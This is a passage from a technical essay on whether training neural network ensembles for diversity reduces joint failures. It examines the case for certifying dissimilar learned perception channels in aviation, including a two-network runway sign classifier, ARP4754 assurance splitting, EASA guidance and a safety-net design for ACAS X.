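Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles of three or four networks on four image collections, using four penalties, in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, but of 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and did not significantly change another 29%. On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks classified 71.5% of images correctly, compared with 71.1% under a moderate penalty and 70.2% under a stronger one. Discouraging diversity did no harm in 74% of the large-network ensembles tested.

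A diversity penalty can harm large classification networks because they already give most images the right class with high confidence. If every member of an ensemble puts nearly 100% on the right class, the members can differ only if at least one becomes less sure or wrong. Abe and colleagues checked this by looking at the test images on which the penalty had increased diversity the most, and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly. By the same reasoning, the penalty should not harm networks that estimate a number, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel, and large regression ensembles did benefit from it.

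One reply is that Abe and colleagues measured the accuracy of an averaged prediction, while a 1-out-of-2 system needs only one right answer. The difference can matter, since the same penalty raised the 1-out-of-5 accuracy of Gottschalk's five networks and lowered their majority-vote accuracy. But the gain was only one percentage point, and the networks were wrong on about 9% of images. The objection is stronger for a vehicle's channels, which must be right almost always. If a channel fails on one input in 10,000 and a penalty makes one in 1,000 of its correct answers wrong, its error rate rises elevenfold. ρ then has to fall by about the same factor before the pair is any safer.

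A penalty like Gottschalk's avoids part of this problem because it applies only to images that at least one network gets wrong. But once both networks classify every training image correctly, as large networks nearly can, J is zero and has no effect.

Recent work has not settled whether explicitly training for diversity helps. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) concludes that chance differences from initial weights and data order are often sufficient, and that the benefit of explicit methods for large models remains disputed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applied negative correlation learning to language models and found no significant difference from ordinary ensembles on data unlike the training data. It suggests that, much as in learner collusion, a model that spreads probability over many possible words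 can appear different in many ways without being so. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), extra diversity did not help ensembles of diffusion models, which generate images, although ensembles gained more when the individual models were weak or specialised.

*Enhancing Time Series Classification with Diversity-Driven Neural Network Ensembles* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that separately trained networks settle into similar solutions. It trains them one after another, with a penalty that makes each learn features distinct from those of its predecessors. These four studies concern different tasks and none measures how often perception channels fail together, so they are only weak evidence on whether diversity training reduces joint failures. The two that report testing added diversity in large generative models found no benefit.

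### When changing the data works better

A loss term can only divide the cues in the training images between networks. It may lead one network to rely on a cow's shape and the other on the grass, but it cannot make either network recognise something that no training image shows.

In Gottschalk's experiments, changing the inputs lowered ρ more than changing the loss did. When all five networks saw the same images, a penalty of λ = 10 lowered ρ from 0.67 to 0.53. When each network saw a different view of a digit, ρ was 0.24 without a penalty. Adding the penalty to the different views did not help further. At λ = 10, ρ fell to 0.22, but the share of digits that at least one network got right also fell, from 97% to 96%. At λ = 100, that share was 88%. The two experiments used different symbols, so the size of the advantage from different views is uncertain. Gottschalk and colleagues leave open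 whether the penalty would help with real sensors and harder tasks.

In Geirhos's comparison, training on repainted photographs reduced the overlap between a network's errors and an ordinary network's much more than changing the architecture did. Abe and colleagues reviewed earlier methods for encouraging diversity and found significant gains only for small networks or where the method used additional training data. Methods that make networks disagree on unlabelled images also depend on additional data.

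Developers without new recordings can alter the ones they have. Data augmentation trains a network on rotated, cropped or otherwise changed copies of its examples, usually with all the changes mixed together. *EnsAug* (2026), which analyzes human movement, instead trains a separate specialist network on each kind of change. For road images, one channel might learn from copies with altered textures and another from copies with simulated fog. This costs less than collecting new data, but every copy keeps the original label and scene, so all the specialists learn from the same labeling mistakes and have the same gaps in their recordings.

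Changes to the training data should be judged as penalties are, by whether they reduce joint failures. Splitting the CIFAR-10 training set, for example, lowered ρ but raised joint failures. Training channels on different data helps when each channel still gets enough data to be accurate on its own.

At the error rates that vehicles need, the training data also contain almost no shared mistakes for a penalty to act on. With ρ = 0.01, two channels that each fail on one input in 10,000 produce about one joint failure in a million labelled images. A developer who finds and labels more such images does not need a penalty, because ordinary cross-entropy already trains both networks towards the right answer.

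## Dissimilar networks in a certification argument

Developers who want to put a learned channel in an aircraft have to convince an aviation authority that it is safe enough for its job. They can ask the authority to accept two dissimilar networks because of how they were built, without claiming a joint failure rate. They cannot make the case by measuring how rarely two good networks fail together, because that takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

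### Assurance levels and how designers split them

Aviation engineers assign each function a design assurance level (DAL) based on the worst effect its failure could have. Level A covers failures that could destroy the aircraft, B hazardous failures, C major ones, D minor ones, and E those with no effect on safety. The level determines how much work developers must do to avoid and find mistakes. At level C, for example, the software standard DO-178C requires them to trace the detailed design back to the requirements and to show that their tests have run every statement in the program. At level D it requires neither. No formula converts an assurance level into a failure rate.

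A designer can divide this work between several items, meaning separate pieces of hardware or software. ARP4754, the industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, lets a level A function rest on two independent items at level B, a level B function on two at C, and a level C function on two at D. Alternatively, one item can keep the function's full level while the other goes as low as C for a level A function or D for a level B function. Lower levels are acceptable because errors would have to take effect in both items together to cause harm.

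The reduction therefore depends on independence, and the Certification Management Team distinguishes two kinds. Items have development independence if different people design and build them in different ways. They have functional independence if their requirements specify different functions. Only functional independence protects against a mistake in the requirements. The team states that rewriting a requirement in another form, such as a diagram instead of text, does not create functional independence.

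Engineers check independence with a common mode analysis. They list every place where the safety assessment assumes that two things fail separately, then work through a questionnaire of possible shared causes for each. The authorities found that this standard method says too little about development errors, so they recommend an additional assessment:

1. Find every place where a single development error could defeat the independence that prevents a catastrophic failure, ignoring any protection already in the design.
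2. For each place, record which errors the design would contain and which it would not.
3. Add protection where it is feasible and useful, and justify whatever exposure remains.

The assessment is qualitative. The authorities tell applicants not to assign numerical probabilities to development errors, and they call the judgement "inherently subjective". They wrote the method for catastrophic failures on large aircraft, so it does not bind makers of less critical systems. It is still the most detailed official account of what makes two items independent, and it can be applied to a pair of neural networks.

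### The runway sign classifier

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, built such a pair for a system that reads airport signs from a forward-facing camera. They describe three versions of the system. The first shows pilots the signs it has found, and level D is enough because the pilots still look out of the window. The second warns the crew or brakes automatically if the aircraft is about to pass a holding position sign without permission, which calls for level C. The third would steer the aircraft along the taxiways by itself and would need level B or A. The group had already argued that a single network could meet level D. To reach level C, they added a second network and a safety monitor, and wrote eight requirements for the new architecture.

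| Subject | Requirements | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Two dissimilar networks detect signs separately; a monitor compares them and blocks the output if they differ too much | YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, with a monitor |
| Networks and data | Different architectures; independent datasets for training and testing | A one-stage detector with a 19-layer backbone and a two-stage detector with a 50-layer one; images from the flight simulators FlightGear and X-Plane |
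| Implementation | Different programming languages; different electronic hardware | MATLAB and Python; tests on the models only, not on aircraft hardware |
| People | Different people implement each network; different people or groups verify each | A different developer for each network |

The monitor compares the sign class and the position of the bounding box. It measures the overlap between the two boxes by intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If the classes match and the overlap is large enough, the monitor forwards YOLOv2's answer. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

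Dmitriev and colleagues chose the minimum overlap by running both networks on the FlightGear test images. The overlaps averaged 0.66 and roughly followed a beta distribution. The group set the threshold at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. This threshold is lenient, since two boxes of equal size pass even if one is displaced sideways by half its width, and the usual minimum for counting a detection is 0.5. Under the fitted distribution, it blocks only about 2% of signs, and the group could have raised it to about 0.4 before losing 5%.

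### The argument in five steps

Written as a list of premises and a conclusion, the case for level C is as follows.

1. A failure of the warning function would have major effects, so the function needs level C.
2. Each network meets level D on its own.
3. The networks are so different that an error in one is unlikely to be in the other as well.
4. If one network errs and the other does not, the monitor notices and blocks the output.
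5. Two level D networks and a monitor can therefore provide a level C function.

The first two premises are reasonable, and the last step follows ARP4754's rule. The argument depends on whether the networks err differently and whether the monitor detects the errors that matter.

The architecture also has to make up for evidence that cannot be obtained for neural networks. The group analysed 23 objectives that become relevant at level C. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the network models instead of the final code. For the remaining five, they relied on the two networks and the monitor. Those five include tracing the design to the requirements, which nobody can do for millions of learned weights, and measuring how much of the program the tests run. A single image runs practically all of a network's code, so the measurement gives almost no information about the network.

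Such objectives are meant to expose unintended behaviour. A second network with equally untraceable weights does not make the first traceable, and it helps only if the two networks' unintended behaviour differs. All five justifications therefore depend on the third premise.

The approach is also hard to extend beyond level C. Splitting a level C function works because the items only have to reach level D, where the objectives that networks cannot meet do not apply. If two networks were to steer the aircraft at level A, each would need level B and would have to meet those objectives on its own.

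### Two datasets, one set of requirements

Most of the eight requirements protect against ordinary engineering mistakes. A bug in a MATLAB library will not be in its Python counterpart, and a developer who mishandles image coordinates affects only one network. These precautions are worthwhile, but the training images probably matter more for a learned channel, as Geirhos's experiments suggested.

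Training the two networks on different simulators is the most valuable of their differences. FlightGear and X-Plane draw grass, asphalt and light differently, so a quirk of one simulator's graphics can affect the training of only one network. Faster R-CNN had never trained on FlightGear images, but its boxes overlapped YOLOv2's reasonably well on them, which suggests that it had learned more than X-Plane's graphics.

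But the group generated both datasets from the same written requirements. These specify three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego), four kinds of weather, four times of day (dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk), and ranges for the camera's height, distance (10 to 16 metres) and sideways position. They don't include night, so if both datasets follow the requirements, neither network was trained on images of signs in the dark. The requirements also don't mention signs that are damaged, half buried in snow or hidden behind a vehicle.

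Dmitriev and colleagues treat a dataset as equivalent to a network's high-level requirements, because the data define what the network does. By that reasoning, two datasets generated from one list are two versions of the same requirements, and the Certification Management Team does not accept that as functional independence. The networks also share the camera, the video preprocessing, the list of sign classes and the use of simulated images instead of photographs. Dmitriev and colleagues do not state whether the networks' backbones were pretrained on the same photographs.

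The authorities expect an applicant who relies on diversity to describe what remains the same as well as what differs. The eight requirements cover only the differences. A common mode analysis of this system would have to add the shared list of conditions, and a reviewer would probably notice the missing night images at once. The group could then generate them, which would remove that shared gap but not the ones that neither the developers nor the reviewers think of.

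### When the monitor has nothing to compare

The monitor protects against the networks' errors only when those errors differ.

| YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the sign correctly | Reads the sign correctly | The correct sign passes |
| Reads the sign correctly | Misses it or misreads it | The monitor blocks the output |
| Misreads the sign | Misreads it in another way | The monitor blocks the output |
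| Misreads the sign | Misreads it in the same way | The wrong sign passes |
| Misses the sign | Misses the sign | No output and no warning |

The last case, in which neither network reports a sign, is the dangerous one for a system meant to stop an aircraft from entering a runway without permission. The paper does not discuss it, but the monitor would have no classes or boxes to compare. It also could not treat the lack of detections as suspicious, because the networks also report nothing on stretches of taxiway without signs.

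*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes an error that two networks might share. It was written by staff at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera systems for aircraft. One detector reported a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images showed the R66 helicopter, whose rotor rests on a part shaped much like a cone. A second network trained on pictures of the same helicopter could easily make the same mistake, and a monitor comparing the two outputs would then accept it.

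The classifier is a 2-out-of-2 voting system. Its advantage over a single network is that it marks the output as invalid when one network misses a sign, so the crew know that something is wrong. An Airbus computer that shuts itself down hands over to a standby, but this system has no third channel to take over. If the aircraft brakes whenever the output is invalid, it may stop for no reason at up to one sign in 20. If it does nothing, an invalid output protects the aircraft no better than a miss, unless the crew react to the flag.

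A 1-out-of-2 rule would suit this hazard better because it reduces misses, but it would also cause more false warnings, and crews learn to ignore a system that often warns for no reason. Under either rule, the aircraft gets no warning when both networks miss the sign.

### No count of joint failures

Dmitriev and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They report the overlap between the two networks' boxes and an average detection precision of 100% for Faster R-CNN on its test set. They do not report how many signs both networks missed or misread, or how their overlap calculation treated signs that only one network found.

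The developers interpret the spread of the overlaps as consistent with the networks' dissimilarity, but two networks can draw somewhat different boxes around every sign they find and still miss exactly the same signs. Availability does not reveal joint failures either. The monitor never blocks a pair of networks that make all their mistakes together, so such a pair would have 100% availability. The authorities want applicants to give equal attention to wrong outputs and lost outputs, but the developers chose the threshold to limit lost outputs, and the paper does not estimate how many wrong outputs still get through.

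The group could easily have counted joint failures, because it had both networks and two simulators that can produce any number of labelled images. Suppose each network misses one sign in 100. Over 10,000 test signs, independent networks would both miss about one, while networks with an error correlation of 0.5 would both miss about 50. Distinguishing these cases does not require a billion hours of flight. Simulated images cannot establish the joint failure rate at a real airport, but a high count would be enough to refute the third premise.

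### Is assurance credit a matter of judgement?

Defenders of the classifier can reasonably reply that the group claims level C and did not multiply the networks' failure probabilities to claim a rate of one in 100 million. Aviation has always given credit for dissimilar design on the basis of engineering judgement, without measuring the protection it gives. The defenders argue that if the authorities do not require Airbus to measure the correlation between failures, they should not require it for a pair of neural networks whose failure would have only major effects.

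A level C system can benefit from a second network even if the error correlation ρ is well above zero. Classifiers with the same training data repeat about three quarters of each other's errors, so even a similar network would expose about a quarter of the first network's errors, and using two simulators should expose more. The authorities also accept that complete protection against shared errors may be impractical. They compare the problem to a burst tyre or engine fragments, where designers separate the systems as far as the airframe allows and then justify the remaining risk.

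However, the reasons that support a qualitative judgement for ordinary software are weaker for learned networks. Airbus used dissimilarity as an extra precaution for programs that already had few errors, whereas a network at level D makes many errors and the designer relies on the other network to catch them. Most measurements on networks that learned from similar data also contradict the judgement that two separately developed networks will mostly err on different inputs.

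Engineers can count the joint failures of perception networks in an afternoon because these networks fail often enough. They cannot do the same for flight control programs, which hardly ever fail. An authority could leave the final decision to judgement and still require the applicant to report the signs that both networks missed and what those signs had in common. Ashmore and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for conventional software. They rate diverse design as a moderate help against every channel producing the same undetected wrong output, and extensive, imaginative testing as a significant help.

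### What regulators and standards bodies accept

No aviation authority has a final rule for this situation. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of its concept paper, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It sets out objectives EASA expects to need for approval but is not definitive guidance. EASA (2026) then released a proposed third issue, with comments due by 12 August 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap, before a consolidation phase.

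EASA's approach, learning assurance, replaces some of the evidence expected from ordinary software with requirements for managing a network's data, training and testing. Dmitriev and colleagues compared its objectives with those of DO-178C and found that learning assurance has no equivalent for tracing a network's design to its requirements or for showing that tests cover the detailed design. EASA therefore does not ask for evidence that networks cannot provide, and puts more weight on the data requirements, which the two runway networks share.

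In the project with Daedalean, Cima and colleagues are more optimistic about combining networks. They compare an ensemble of networks to dissimilar software and expect different models to behave differently on images unlike the training data, so disagreement can serve as a warning. This is a sensible use of a second network, because when two networks disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because networks often share their errors on unusual images. Cima and colleagues also note that their conclusions do not bind EASA in future approvals.

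The four authorities in the Certification Management Team are stricter. They treat diversity as protection only against the errors it targets, and warn against adding differences for their own sake. They also require careful development alongside diversity, because neither can replace the other. The main guidance in their report does not discuss neural networks, but a pair of networks would almost certainly face the same questions in a system whose failure would be catastrophic.

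Other industries have reached similar positions on ordinary software. Ashmore and colleagues quote guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which warns that several versions of a program written from the same requirements may not fail independently. An international group of nuclear regulators writes that current practice rests on engineering judgement and that a more scientific basis is still a research question. By contrast, one criterion in the US military's airworthiness handbook calls for a common mode failure probability of about one in a billion, verified by fault trees and hazard analysis, but the handbook gives no detailed advice on how to achieve that for software.

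ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, has a rule close to ARP4754's. It grades requirements from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D, and lets a developer split one ASIL D requirement between two elements at ASIL B. The developer must first show that the elements are sufficiently independent, by analysing both common causes of failure and failures that spread from one element to the other. Two copies of the same software do not normally qualify. UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving products, leaves the architecture to the developer but requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, in which the developer must defend any claim that two channels are independent. The TIGARS project, a study of self-driving vehicles led by the British consultancy Adelard, advises against assuming that diverse channels are independent.

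EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States have been working together since 2019 on a standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, still describe it as forthcoming. They also cite the runway sign classifier as a demonstration that learned systems can fit existing methods up to level C, while higher levels need assurance methods made for AI. The classifier was a research exercise, and neither paper reports that an authority has approved it.

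### Pairing a network with a channel that does not learn

A designer can avoid many of these problems by making the second channel an ordinary program. The program has no training data in common with the network, its developers can trace its design to requirements, and under ARP4754 the designer can assign it the higher assurance level and the network the lower one.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center studied an unusually strong version of this for collision avoidance. The new ACAS X family of systems uses a table of the best action in every situation to decide whether a pilot should climb, descend or turn. Even a heavily reduced version of the table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, but current flight computers have about half a gigabyte. A neural network can learn the table and takes up far less memory, but it gets some entries wrong, and a wrong entry could send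 one aircraft towards another.

Their solution, called a safety net, stores the network's mistakes:

1. Divide each input, such as the distance and heading of the other aircraft, into a fixed set of values, so that the number of possible situations is finite.
2. Train the network on every situation in the original table.
3. Run the trained network on all of them and compare its answers with the table.
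4. Save the correct answer for each situation that the network gets wrong.
5. In flight, round the measurements to the nearest stored situation. If it is on the list of mistakes, use the saved answer. Otherwise use the network's.

The table shows the results for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. The numbers of saved answers are calculated from the other figures.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
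|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Saved answers | about 7,500 | about 800,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 MB | 223 MB |

The combined system gives the same answer as the table in all of these situations. The network and the list of corrections never fail on the same input in this fixed set, because the developers built the list from the network's failures. A less accurate network would give the same result with a longer list.

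The paper states the guarantee's limits. It covers only the fixed set of values, and inputs between them are rounded, whereas the original system interpolates. The open-source systems also fix the speeds of both aircraft in the horizontal case, and a full version would have many more situations. The network and the corrections still share one possible cause of error, because the original table is the specification for both. If the table recommends the wrong manoeuvre, the safety net will too.

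A perception channel cannot have a safety net of this kind. Collision avoidance takes only a few numbers as input, and the right answer for every combination was already known. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, as Cima and colleagues point out, and no table lists what each possible image shows. Developers could store the images that a network gets wrong, but the camera will almost never record exactly the same image again.

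An ordinary second channel for perception therefore has to do the job differently, which the authorities call functional independence. They recommend that the alternative be simpler and use fewer sensors. For the runway warning, one candidate is a program that compares the aircraft's satellite position with an airport map and warns the crew when they approach a holding position. It does not use the camera, so darkness, snow on the signs and gaps in the training images do not affect it.

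Such a program can fail if its map is out of date, or if satellite signals are jammed or too imprecise to tell two neighbouring taxiways apart. But these faults have little to do with what makes a sign hard to see, so in Littlewood and Miller's terms the covariance between the two channels' difficulty should be small. If the map program can trigger the warning on its own, it can be built to level C by established methods, and the network can detect what the map lacks, such as a temporary sign. If the designer instead requires both channels to agree, an outdated map could block the warning even when the network has read the sign correctly.
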